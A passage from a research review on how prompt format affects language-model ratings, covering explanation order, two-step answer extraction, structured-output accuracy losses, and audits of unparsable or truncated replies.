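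Their other comparisons tested the explanation-first prompt against a rating-only prompt. With the March 2023 version of GPT-4, explaining first raised accuracy on the same statements from 64.9% to 68.4%. On a newer set of statements, it raised the F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, from 60.5 to 65.5. On a set of English news articles with three possible labels, F1 rose only from 58.6 to 60.0. These results favour explaining over giving only a rating, but they don't show the effect of order because these comparisons had no rating-first prompt. The model version mattered at least as much, since the same explanation-first prompt scored 68.4% with the March version and 64.9% with the June one.

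Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, had models judge whether other models' replies were harmful, revealed personal information, agreed with a reference answer and so on. A human annotator had labelled every item. Two of the prompts were almost identical, which makes this comparison more closely controlled. Both asked for a verdict and an explanation of at most 50 words in a structured format called JSON, but one put the verdict first and the other put the explanation first.

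Across 30 models, the verdict-first prompt did slightly worse on average, with the clearest losses among the smaller models. The comparison used reduced datasets of about 30 items each, roughly 240 in all. The researchers then dropped the verdict-first prompt and never ran it on the full 534 items. One person supplied all the labels, so "correct" means agreement with that person on questions such as whether a reply could harm a brand. Some of the 30 models also reason before they reply, so the visible order matters less for them. Although the effect was small, the length limit and near-identical wording make this better evidence about order than the GPT-4 comparison.

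### Ratings of text quality

Much of the advice to ask for explanations goes back to *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023), which compared four ways to end a prompt that asks a model to rate text. Two were already popular. G-Eval ended its prompt with the name of the quality and the words "(score only)". An earlier paper by Chiang and Lee ended its prompt with a question such as "How coherent is the sample?" and a scale, and left the form of the reply open. Chiang and Lee then added "rate-explain", which asked for the rating and then an explanation, and "analyze-rate", which asked for an analysis and then the rating. This report calls the four formats, in order, rating-only, free text, rating-first and reason-first.

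A 2023 version of ChatGPT rated each text 20 times. The researchers averaged the 20 ratings and correlated the averages with human ratings. The texts came from two existing datasets, SummEval (summaries of news articles) and Topical-Chat (replies in conversations). The table gives Pearson correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation.

| Quality rated | Rating-only | Free text | Rating-first | Reason-first |
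| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries: coherence | 0.344 | 0.460 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Summaries: consistency | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.361 | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Conversation: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Conversation: coherence | 0.443 | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
| Conversation: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
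| Conversation: groundedness | 0.358 | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.725 |

The free-text prompt did better than the rating-only prompt on seven of the eight qualities. Chiang and Lee first assumed that the model was using the free text to justify its ratings, but most of its replies were just a number, as they had been under the rating-only prompt. They concluded that what the model is allowed to write matters more than what it actually writes. But the two prompts also differed in wording, since one ended in a question with a scale and the other in a label. A fairer test would use the same question in both prompts and change only the restriction on the reply.

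It is also surprising that rating-first correlations were higher than rating-only ones on all eight qualities, because an explanation that comes after the rating cannot have influenced it. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that ratings close to people's are easier to explain. They did not test this idea, and their results give some reason to doubt it. If having to explain the ratings improved them, rating-first should have done better than free text, which usually produced no explanation, but it did better on only four of the eight qualities and worse on the other four. Much of the gain over rating-only may have come from dropping "(score only)" from the prompt.

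Averaging is another possible explanation, which the study also did not test. If a prompt makes the model answer 4 nearly every time, the average of 20 replies is 4 for many texts, so the averages don't distinguish those texts. If another prompt makes the replies vary between 3 and 5, the averages take values such as 3.8 and 4.1 and can rank the texts more finely. In one check consistent with this explanation, Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which makes replies vary less. G-Eval's correlations dropped considerably, while those of the two explanation prompts hardly changed in most cases.

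Putting the reason first gave a higher Pearson correlation than putting the rating first on seven of the eight qualities, all but relevance. But Chiang and Lee saw no significant advantage for either order and suggested averaging ratings from both. On a second measure, which compares only the ranking of the texts, each order did better on two of the four summary qualities. For the conversations, the paper reports the same value of this measure for both orders on each of the four qualities, which is probably a copying error.

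Asking for explanations kept its advantage over G-Eval when the researchers changed the temperature and when they put a persona in front of the prompt. But they tested only one model on two datasets, and they left out open models after one followed the instructions poorly in a trial. They recommended always asking ChatGPT to explain or analyse when rating, but their evidence comes from a model that is now more than three years old.

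*LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) examined whether a format makes a model harsher or milder overall, which correlations would not reveal. Four OpenAI models rated 25 sets of computer-generated conversations for problems such as repetition and contradiction, on a scale from 1 (no problems) to 10 (severe problems), so higher ratings are harsher. In one configuration, which asked for the answer in JSON, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 5.34 with the reasons first, 3.26 with the score first and 3.13 with the score alone. This model was therefore about two points harsher when it wrote its reasons first, but asking it for reasons after the score hardly changed its ratings.

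A later version of GPT-4 behaved differently, so pooling the two versions' results would have misrepresented both. It gave an average score of 6.74 when asked for the score alone, 7.69 when asked for the score and then the reasons, and 7.54 when asked for the reasons first. Asking for reasons raised the average by almost a point, but the order made little difference.

Chen and colleagues report that the June version gave similar reasons in both orders, though its scores differed widely. They conjecture that when the score comes last, the model bases it partly on the reasons it has already written. One of the special rules in their prompt told the model to give more weight to the number of problems than to their impact. A model that has just listed the problems can count them, which might explain why the scores rose. When the researchers removed the special rules, most scores fell and scores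 differed less between formats. That test used only one set of conversations, though with 50 runs per format.

The results do not establish the paper's further suggestion that putting reasons first leads to a more comprehensive understanding of the task. The researchers chose only sets that contained at least one problem, but nobody determined how severe the problems were. The researchers also decided not to compare the ratings with human ones, because they considered the task subjective. The ratings that averaged 5.34 could therefore be more accurate than those that averaged 3.26, or they could be too harsh.

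### Opinions and values

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* compares models' answers to questions about values with human answers. Four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, giving either a number alone or a justification followed by a number. The table shows the mean squared difference between the models' answers and the average answers of American respondents, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1. For comparison, the difference is 0.009 between American and British respondents and 0.069 between German and Iranian respondents.

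| Model | Greedy, rating-only | Greedy, reason-first | Sampling, rating-only | Sampling, reason-first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.188 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.130 | 0.059 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.199 | 0.074 | 0.062 |

The effect of justifying an answer before giving it depended on how the software picked tokens. With sampling, justifying first reduced Mistral's distance from the American averages from 0.041 to 0.022. With greedy decoding, it doubled the distance from 0.094 to 0.188. Qwen's distance also fell with sampling and rose with greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, a reason-first answer depends on a single explanation, which may be untypical. The paper recommends asking for reasons first and sampling dozens of replies. That would have brought three of the four models closer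 to the American averages but doubled EuroLLM's distance.

The effect of giving reasons first also depends on the measure. People's answers to different survey questions are correlated. For example, someone who wants a larger role for religion is more likely to hold certain views about family. The paper therefore also measured how far the correlations between a model's answers were from those between people's answers. With sampling, giving reasons first brought Mistral's average answers closest to the American ones but raised its distance on this measure from 1.17 to 1.62. For comparison, distances between the human populations of different countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

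All 143 questions were asked in one conversation, so earlier justifications may have influenced later answers and caused part of the difference between the formats. Asking each question in a separate conversation would remove this effect.

The housing study shows that the order of the rating and the reason can affect answers to opinion questions even when the question, the respondent's profile and the scale stay fixed. It has no equivalent comparison of the formats with human answers. Whether Gemma's lower support under the reason-first prompt was an improvement depends on what the evaluator wanted Gemma's answers to represent.

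### How much reasoning comes before the verdict

A setting called reasoning effort usually lets evaluators adjust how much a reasoning model writes before its visible answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared low and medium effort in ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged 600 answers to difficult exam questions. Each model received the question, the answer and the official solution, and returned only a verdict of correct or incorrect.

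Changing the effort altered accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points and did not significantly change how lenient the judges were. But on average, 2.0% of all verdicts switched between low and medium effort, and 13.5% did on the 47 most ambiguous items. The researchers' test found no significant effect on these switches, but it detects imbalances, such as more switches to "correct" than to "incorrect". It can therefore miss many switches that cancel out, as Phi's changes did in the housing study. Some of the switches may also be ordinary variation between runs.

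This result does not prove that reasoning before a verdict is unimportant. Judges still reason somewhat at low effort, and the study had no condition without reasoning. A judge given the official solution often needs only to compare two answers. And for 553 of the 600 items, at least 90% of the judge configurations agreed, so the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth. This guaranteed high accuracy on those items and left little room for a difference to appear.

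Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the models rate sentences for toxicity and for sentiment (how positive or negative they are) and compared the ratings with people's. They varied the scale, the amount of detail in the prompt and the model, but not the reasoning effort. These choices mattered more for toxicity, where the human raters agreed less. A single change moved the average rating by more than 0.2 points on a 7-point scale in 28% of cases for toxicity and 3% for sentiment. If reasoning effort follows the same pattern, it would affect moral ratings more than the marking of exam answers, but this has yet to be tested.

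### The case for each order

Putting reasons first is best supported for tasks that have steps to work through and a right answer. The gains are large in mathematics and small in fact-checking and in judging other models' replies. The World Values Survey paper also makes a practical argument that, because people who use chatbots usually get several sentences, a rating that follows a justification may be closer to what they actually read. The drawbacks are that replies are longer and the rating depends on whatever explanation the model happens to write. Longer prompts with worked examples can also produce more formatting failures, as Biskupski and Kleber found on one of their datasets.

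Rating-first prompts suit an evaluator who wants an explanation without changing the rating much. Qwen and Gemma in the housing study, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in the conversation ratings, gave nearly the same ratings with these prompts as with rating-only prompts. Rating-first also takes little compute, because the software can stop as soon as the number appears. But Phi and the later version of GPT-4 gave noticeably different ratings just because the prompt included a request for an explanation after the rating, so an evaluator cannot assume that the two formats are interchangeable for a new model.

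For opinions and values, the choice of format depends on the purpose of the rating. Many surveys have respondents choose an option without writing anything, and the rating-only format is closest in form to that. An evaluator who wants a considered judgment has more reason to ask for the argument first. Cai and colleagues propose having people answer in all three formats, which would show whether writing a reason first shifts people's answers in the same direction as the models'.

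## Experiments on splitting the request into two steps

With a reason-first prompt, the model still has to use one reply both to work out its answer and to put it in a form that a parser can read. A two-step prompt can leave the formatting to a separate request for a number, a letter or a structured record. Most experiments on this approach use mathematics and science questions, where researchers can check whether splitting the request makes answers more accurate.

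### The first two-step prompts

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) followed each question with "Let's think step by step" and let the model write. A second prompt repeated the question and the model's reasoning, then added an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". With text-davinci-002, accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems rose from 17.7% without reasoning to 78.7%. On a set of common-sense questions, it fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

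The wording of the final sentence mattered too. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the prompt without reasoning scored 12.7% with one closing phrase and 54.3% with "The answer is". Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the parser probably found no yes or no in most of the replies to the first phrase. Reasoning seemed to add 42 points with that phrase, but it lowered accuracy by 2 points with "The answer is".

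Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, asked five models to answer in structured formats (JSON, XML or YAML). Strict formats usually lowered scores on reasoning tasks. When the models answered in ordinary language and then converted their answers in a second step, they did nearly as well as with ordinary language alone, although Llama 3 8B made some conversion errors. Part of the loss occurred because the format changed the order of the reply. In OpenAI's JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON, GPT-3.5 put the answer before the reasoning in every reply on one task. On classification tasks, such as choosing among 49 diagnoses, models often did as well or better in JSON mode than in ordinary language.

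### Requesting a format and enforcing it

The studies by Tam and colleagues left open whether models do worse because the prompt requests a format or because constrained decoding enforces it. Enforcement can change answers because the software blocks tokens one at a time without looking ahead. Suppose an evaluator permits only the replies "Wrong" and "Not wrong". Without this restriction, the model would reply "Wrong" half of the time and begin with "Not" the other half, continuing with "sure" in 90% of those cases and "wrong" in 10%. It would therefore reply "Wrong" ten times as often as "Not wrong". Under constrained decoding, every reply that begins with "Not" must continue with "wrong", so the two verdicts come out equally often.

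In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two losses separately. They tested six open-weight models and four available only through their developers' services. The tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing assignments. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a markup language for scientific documents. The "tax" is the score with free-form answers minus the score with a required format. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over the three reasoning tasks and the formats tested.

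| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
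| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Lee and colleagues also tested the open-weight models on identical prompts with and without the decoder enforcing the format. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was already present when the prompt only requested the format. Requesting a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. They call the loss from enforcement minor, though it is more than a quarter of the total.

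Enforcement raised the share of outputs in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%. Accuracy, which counts correct answers even when their format is invalid, fell slightly from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free-form answers. An evaluator who looked only at valid-answer rates would have seen a large improvement, even though the answers were no more accurate.

The three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt requested a format, and two of them did better on the logic puzzles, apparently because the template led them through the steps. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the models cope with formats because of special training or general ability, since the developers don't publish enough detail. Even these models can fail when software enforces the format. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 59 points when it was forced to answer in XML. It often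 filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which is valid XML but not an answer. Enforcing JSON didn't cause a similar drop, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained the model mainly for that format.

### Leaving the format to a second pass

Lee and colleagues then split the request into two calls. The first asked for an answer without mentioning a format, and the second asked the model to put that answer into the required format. Compared with answering in the format directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations, by 6.8 points on average, and worsened it in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before giving a single formatted reply improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11.

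The second pass also helped with writing, which has no single right answer, so another language model judged the quality. Writing directly in LaTeX lowered the scores of the five models in this test by 4.8 to 15.7 points, while reformatting afterwards lowered them by 0.5 to 7.0. The judge gave similar scores after the researchers stripped out the markup, so the writing itself had become worse.

On some tasks, the second pass scored higher than the free-form answers it was supposed to reformat. On the science questions, the average gain was 7 points for Qwen3 8B and 8 for Olmo 3.1 32B. Copying an answer cannot make it more accurate. The second call also included the task description, so the model may have corrected some wrong answers. It may also have chosen an option where the first reply had none that the parser could read. Either way, the second step influenced the answer, which is a problem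 if the evaluator wants to know what the model concluded in the first step.

The second pass failed badly in one case. When the second prompt gave Qwen3 8B the formal rules for LaTeX but no examples, accuracy on the logic puzzles was 36 points lower than with free-form answers, compared with 31 points lower for a single pass. When the second prompt included examples, accuracy was slightly higher than with free-form answers.

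### Long schemas and hard problems

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much a format reduces a model's performance depends on the model's spare capacity. The main experiments used 100 of the hardest problems from a collection of competition mathematics. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results in four output modes.

| Output mode | Accuracy | Tokens per reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
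| Free-form reasoning | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, no prescribed fields | 51% | 436 |
| Long JSON schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

A schema is a list of the fields that an answer must contain. The long schema had the model restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list possible pitfalls and check every step, among other things. In function calling, the model fills in the inputs of a function that a developer has defined. The software required a function call here, and GPT-4o-mini wrote only the inputs, with no reasoning. When the call was optional, it used the function on 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. The fall to 10% is therefore probably due more to skipping the reasoning than to the syntax of function calls. The drop from 60% to 51% in plain JSON mode could be due to chance.

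Fan also tested delayed formatting, in which the prompt told the model to solve the problem in ordinary language first and then write the solution in JSON. Both phases were in one prompt and one reply, so this was a one-step prompt by this report's definition. Fan calculated how much of the lost accuracy it recovered as

recovery = (delayed − simultaneous) / (free-form − simultaneous)

This is (56.7 − 37.4) / (59.6 − 37.4), or 87%, for GPT-4o-mini and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o scored 58.3% with delayed formatting and 53.0% with free-form reasoning, perhaps because the two-phase instructions were more helpful than the very short free-form prompt.

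These recoveries may exaggerate the benefit of delay, because the delayed prompt also asked for much simpler JSON than the long schema did. In a separate test, Fan varied only the schema, with no delay:

| Model | Free-form | Short schema | Medium schema | Long schema |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
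| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

The JSON in the delayed prompt resembled the medium schema, which did not hurt Haiku's performance even without a delay. Simpler JSON could therefore explain Haiku's whole recovery. For GPT-4o-mini, moving from the long schema to the medium one closed only about half of the gap, so the delay itself may also have helped.

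A version with two separate rounds gives better evidence for splitting. The model reasoned first, then submitted its answer through a function. Haiku scored 86%, GPT-4o 51% and GPT-4o-mini 59%, all within five points of their free-form scores of 87%, 56% and 60%. But researchers who collect ratings rarely need a long schema. The short schema had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and none of the four models did noticeably worse with it than with free-form text. With a format that simple, a second call would improve accuracy very little.

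### Two explanations of the loss

Both papers recommend having the model reason first and format its answer afterward, but they explain the loss of accuracy differently. Lee and colleagues attribute it to the prompt, because asking for structure changes how much the model writes and usually shortens its visible reasoning. Correct answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. They suggest that training might make open-weight models resistant, as some closed ones already are. According to Fan, a model has limited capacity for reasoning and following a schema at the same time, so even a resistant model should lose accuracy on problems that are hard enough for it.

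A prompt that requests a format is usually also longer and more demanding, and comparing requested with enforced formats doesn't separate these effects. Fan separated them with a prompt that asked for the same analysis as the long schema, but in ordinary prose. Haiku's accuracy was 88.7% with the short free-form prompt, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with JSON. GPT-4o-mini's was 62.3%, 53.7% and 34.3%. The more detailed instructions lowered accuracy by 8 points for Haiku and 9 for GPT-4o-mini, and having to write in JSON lowered it by another 28 and 19. This supports Fan's view that most of the burden comes from writing in the format.

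Fan had limited replies to 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON replies. In a second test with the same prompt and a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 84.0%, so most of its loss came from the lower limit. GPT-4o-mini's replies were never cut off, and its accuracy rose only two points with the higher limit, so its loss needs another explanation.

The two accounts' predictions differ most clearly when the model and format stay fixed and only the problems get harder. Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and its accuracy was 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free form and three only in JSON, a difference that could be chance. On the graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 4 points lower in JSON, which could also be chance. Fan found a statistically significant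 loss when combining the two sets, but describes that analysis as exploratory.

Other results fit the capacity account poorly. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano scored only 58.1% on the science questions in free form, so they were hard for it. Yet requesting a format changed its score by no more than 4.4 points, and requesting JSON raised it slightly. Fan's main example of a model with capacity to spare, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also in doubt. It first scored 93% with the long schema but scored 60% and 63% in two later runs, while its other scores stayed stable. Fan attributes this to changes in the service that runs the model and keeps the original figure. If the later runs are representative, long schemas can hurt strong models too, and whether they do may depend on the version the evaluator uses.

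### Hiding the options from the first step

Splitting the request also lets evaluators withhold part of the question at first. In *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*, Yan, Sawada and Goyal (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions without the options and asked for a reasoned answer. A second model, the "projector", then received that answer and the options, but not the question, and picked the option that best matched the answer. For mathematics problems, the first step replaced the numbers with variables and asked for a general formula, and the second step turned the formula into runnable code.

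The researchers compared the two-stage method with three one-step methods: the LM Evaluation Harness, which is a widely used testing program; the same program with extra formatting instructions; and a prompt of their own with a matching parser. The table gives the percentage of unparsable answers on GPQA-Diamond, with the model Phi-4 as the projector in the two-stage method.

| Model | Harness | Harness with extra instructions | Custom prompt | Two-stage |
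| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3 | 16.2 | 29.3 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.9 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Phi-4's rates were very high because the harness did not apply its chat template, and the model often returned nothing. The zeros in the last column partly result from the method, because the researchers instructed the projector to pick the closest option even if the match was poor, and not to express uncertainty or reply that no option matched. When they used a simple rule instead of a language model as the projector, 38.9% of Llama's first answers were unparsable. Phi-4, as the projector, chose an option for every one of them.

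The forced choices also affected accuracy. Llama scored 20.7% with the custom one-step prompt and 32.8% with the two-stage method. Unparsable answers to the one-step prompt counted as wrong, and replacing each with a random choice among the four options would have raised that score to about 28%. Guessing could therefore account for more than half of the gain.

Stronger models did worse when they could not see the options. Phi-4's accuracy, for example, fell from 58.1% to 51.5%. Yan and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 37.4 points to 19.7, and to 12.1 with GPT-4o as the projector. They conclude that standard tests exaggerate the differences between models. But the gap would also narrow if the second step supplied guesses for weak models and hiding the options lowered strong models' scores. Extra computation alone probably does not explain the result,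 since the gap did not narrow similarly when the models answered the full question again in light of their first answer.

### Errors that a second step can add

A model answering freely may not commit to a single option. In an example from Kojima and colleagues, a model asked what would be necessary for getting in shape ended with "the answer is B, C, and D". Their rule of taking the first capital letter would record this as B, which happens to be the correct option.

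Yan and colleagues give a similar example with the opposite result. Phi-4 was asked which of several things is not part of an atom. When it could see the options, it correctly chose "isotope". Without them, it gave a rather confused list of molecules, ions, the nucleus, quarks and photons. The projector then chose "nucleus", because it was the only item on the list that was also an option.

Models often give noncommittal answers to moral questions. To the question about breaking a promise, a model might reply that it depends on the promise, the reason for breaking it and the harm to the friend. If the second request requires a number from 1 to 7, the extractor will probably choose one near the middle. Researchers then can't tell a 4 chosen this way from a considered judgment of moderate wrongness. Allowing "no rating" in the second request avoids this problem but produces more missing values.

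An extractor that does well on clear answers may still be unreliable on vague ones. Yan and colleagues' projectors picked the correct option 95.5% to 99.3% of the time when given explanations written by human experts for GPQA-Main, a larger set of the same kind of science questions. But the experts knew the answer and wrote to explain it, whereas a model's explanation may contradict itself or stop early.

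Context can also be lost if the second call includes only the free answer. Without the question, an extractor might interpret "Not very, unless he was counting on you" as a judgment of wrongness, seriousness or likelihood.

Finally, a second call takes longer and, by the estimate of Lee and colleagues, roughly doubles the number of tokens. Making the second call only when the first output cannot be parsed saves time and tokens. Tam and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku reformat such outputs from itself and from Llama 3 8B, and scores in JSON and YAML improved. But with this approach, only some answers go through an extra model. If a model's answers are harder to parse on certain topics, any errors in the repair step will be concentrated in those topics.

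### Opinions and moral judgments

Few studies directly compare one-step and two-step requests for opinions. In the most informative, *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), Maier, Rismal and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash play consumers and state how likely they were to buy various personal care products. The human data came from 57 surveys with 9,300 responses on a scale from 1 to 5.

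The researchers tried three methods. In the first, the model gave only a number. In the second, it wrote a short statement, and a fresh call to the same model converted the statement into a number. The third method replaced the second call with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. This method compared each statement's embedding with those of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and produced a probability for each rating.

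The table shows how closely the distribution of the models' ratings matched that of human ratings. The score is 1 minus the largest difference between models and people in the share of ratings at or below any given point on the scale, so identical distributions score 1.

| Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number only | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Statement, then rating by a second call | 0.72 | 0.59 |
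| Statement, then comparison with reference statements | 0.88 | 0.80 |

When asked for a number, the models mostly answered 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. The methods differed less in how well they ranked the products. Noise in the human data limits how strongly a model's answers can correlate with the human averages. GPT-4o reached 80% of that limit with numbers only, 85% with a second call and 90% with reference statements.

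Maier and colleagues found that the prompt for the second call had to include examples of which kinds of statement deserve which rating. Without them, the ratings bunched together as they had with numbers only. The number-only prompt had no such examples, so the comparison does not separate their effect from the effect of splitting the request. The examples and reference statements also set the scale. The evaluator decides whether "I might try it" becomes a 3 or a 4, and a different decision would shift the results.

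Ratings can have a realistic spread without being informative. When the researchers left out the consumers' age, income and other details, Gemini's ratings matched the human distribution even better, at 0.91 with the reference statements. But its ability to rank the products fell from 92% to 50% of the achievable correlation. Gemini now rated nearly everything positively, as the human respondents did, but its ratings distinguished less well between the products the respondents liked more and those they liked less.

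Survey researchers routinely use two-step methods. In one method in *Survey Response Generation* (2025), a model answers a survey question freely and then classifies its own answer. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, offers the same procedure as a standard option.

No study of moral judgments seems to isolate the effect of splitting the request. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) compares asking for a moral label alone with asking for reasoning and then a label, but the second condition asks for both in a single request. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) asks the model several questions about a broken rule, such as what the rule is for and whom the action affects, before asking for a yes or no. *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) first has the model pose and answer "what if" questions about a scenario, without showing it the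 answer options. These last two designs use several steps but also tell the model what to think about, so any change in its verdicts could come from the added questions rather than the split.

The results from mathematics may not carry over to moral ratings. A finished solution normally contains the answer, so the second step only has to copy it. A free moral answer often contains no number, so a person or model has to judge how wrong "quite a serious breach of trust" is on a scale from 1 to 7. Moral ratings also have no reference answer against which to check the second step. Splitting helps mostly by protecting long reasoning, which a moral rating may not need. Kojima and colleagues found no gain on common-sense questions, and Tam and colleagues found that strict formats sometimes helped with classification, which is more like rating than like writing a proof.

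A fair test would ask the same model the same moral questions in two formats. In the one-step format, the model would give its reasons and then a rating in a single response. In the two-step format, it would answer freely, and a second step would turn that answer into a rating. Both formats would use repeated runs and the same scale, examples and option to give no rating. People would also have to rate the free answers without seeing the model's ratings, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the second step's ratings matched the judgments already in those answers.

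## Audits of ill-formed answers and their causes

A valid-answer rate shows what share of replies a parser could read, but not why it failed on the others. Researchers have found several causes by reading the rejected replies, checking their length and rerunning the same prompts with one setting changed.

Failures are rare in some settings. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems on nine benchmarks, most of which test knowledge or reasoning. Using text patterns, with a language model as a backup, they recovered an answer from 99.9% of the outputs. Failures have been far more common in some studies that ask models to rate people or judge their conduct.

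### A 12-token limit and a withdrawn diagnosis

*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* (Tian, 2026) contains the most detailed audit. Tian asked seven models to rate "a human" and "an AI system" from 1 to 7 on eight attributes, such as creativity, reliability and moral soundness. Each prompt, in English or Chinese, asked about one attribute of either the human or the AI system and told the model to reply with only a number. Of the 6,784 replies, 932 (13.7%) contained no usable rating.

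| Model | Parameters | Invalid replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 billion | 12.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 8.2% |
| Nemotron-Mini 4B | 4 billion | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 × 7 billion | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 80 billion | 0.8% |

Tian's program sorted the invalid replies by their text. It labelled 408 as truncated, 395 as refusals, 70 as hedges (noncommittal replies), 41 as malformed and 18 as out of range, such as a rating of 0 or 8.

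In the version of the article first submitted to the journal, Tian described the invalid replies as mostly genuine refusals. Tian withdrew that description after checking the token log and finding that 915 of the 932 replies ended at the 12-token limit. The first version had also misstated the limit as 40 tokens. Many replies broke off while leading up to a rating, such as Mixtral's "As a responsible and honest assistant, I would rate the emotional". Others were plainly refusals, such as Phi-4-mini's "I cannot score individuals as it would be both unethical and impr".

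The log is not enough to tell whether the 12-token limit caused all 915 failures. All of Mixtral's replies ended at 12 tokens, including the 524 that contained a valid rating. A polite refusal usually takes more than 12 tokens, so it would reach the limit too. An evaluator has to let the models write more to find out how many of the failed replies would have reached a rating.

Tian did this three months later with the same seven models. With a limit of 12 tokens, 84.7% of 3,584 replies gave a valid rating, and with 150 tokens, 87.7% did. The longer limit removed about a fifth of the failures. Nearly all of the gain came from Mixtral, whose valid rate rose from 44.1% to 53.7%, and Nemotron-Mini, whose rate rose from 69.7% to 80.9%. The other five models' rates changed by less than one percentage point.

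About 237 of Mixtral's 512 replies still had no rating at 150 tokens. The program labelled 145 of these as refusals and 60 as hedges. So the withdrawn description fits most of Mixtral's remaining failures, although the 12-token replies were too short to show this.

The 12-token limit had a much larger effect on two reasoning models, which used up their tokens before they reached an answer. All 1,024 replies from gpt-oss-20b were empty, as were 621 of 640 from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b gave a valid rating 89.6% of the time and Nemotron did so every time. In its remaining replies, gpt-oss-20b refused or asked which human or AI system the question referred to.

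A limit on reply length can reduce accuracy even when it seems generous. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models' accuracy on simple arithmetic fell from 72% to 44% when replies were capped at 1,024 tokens.

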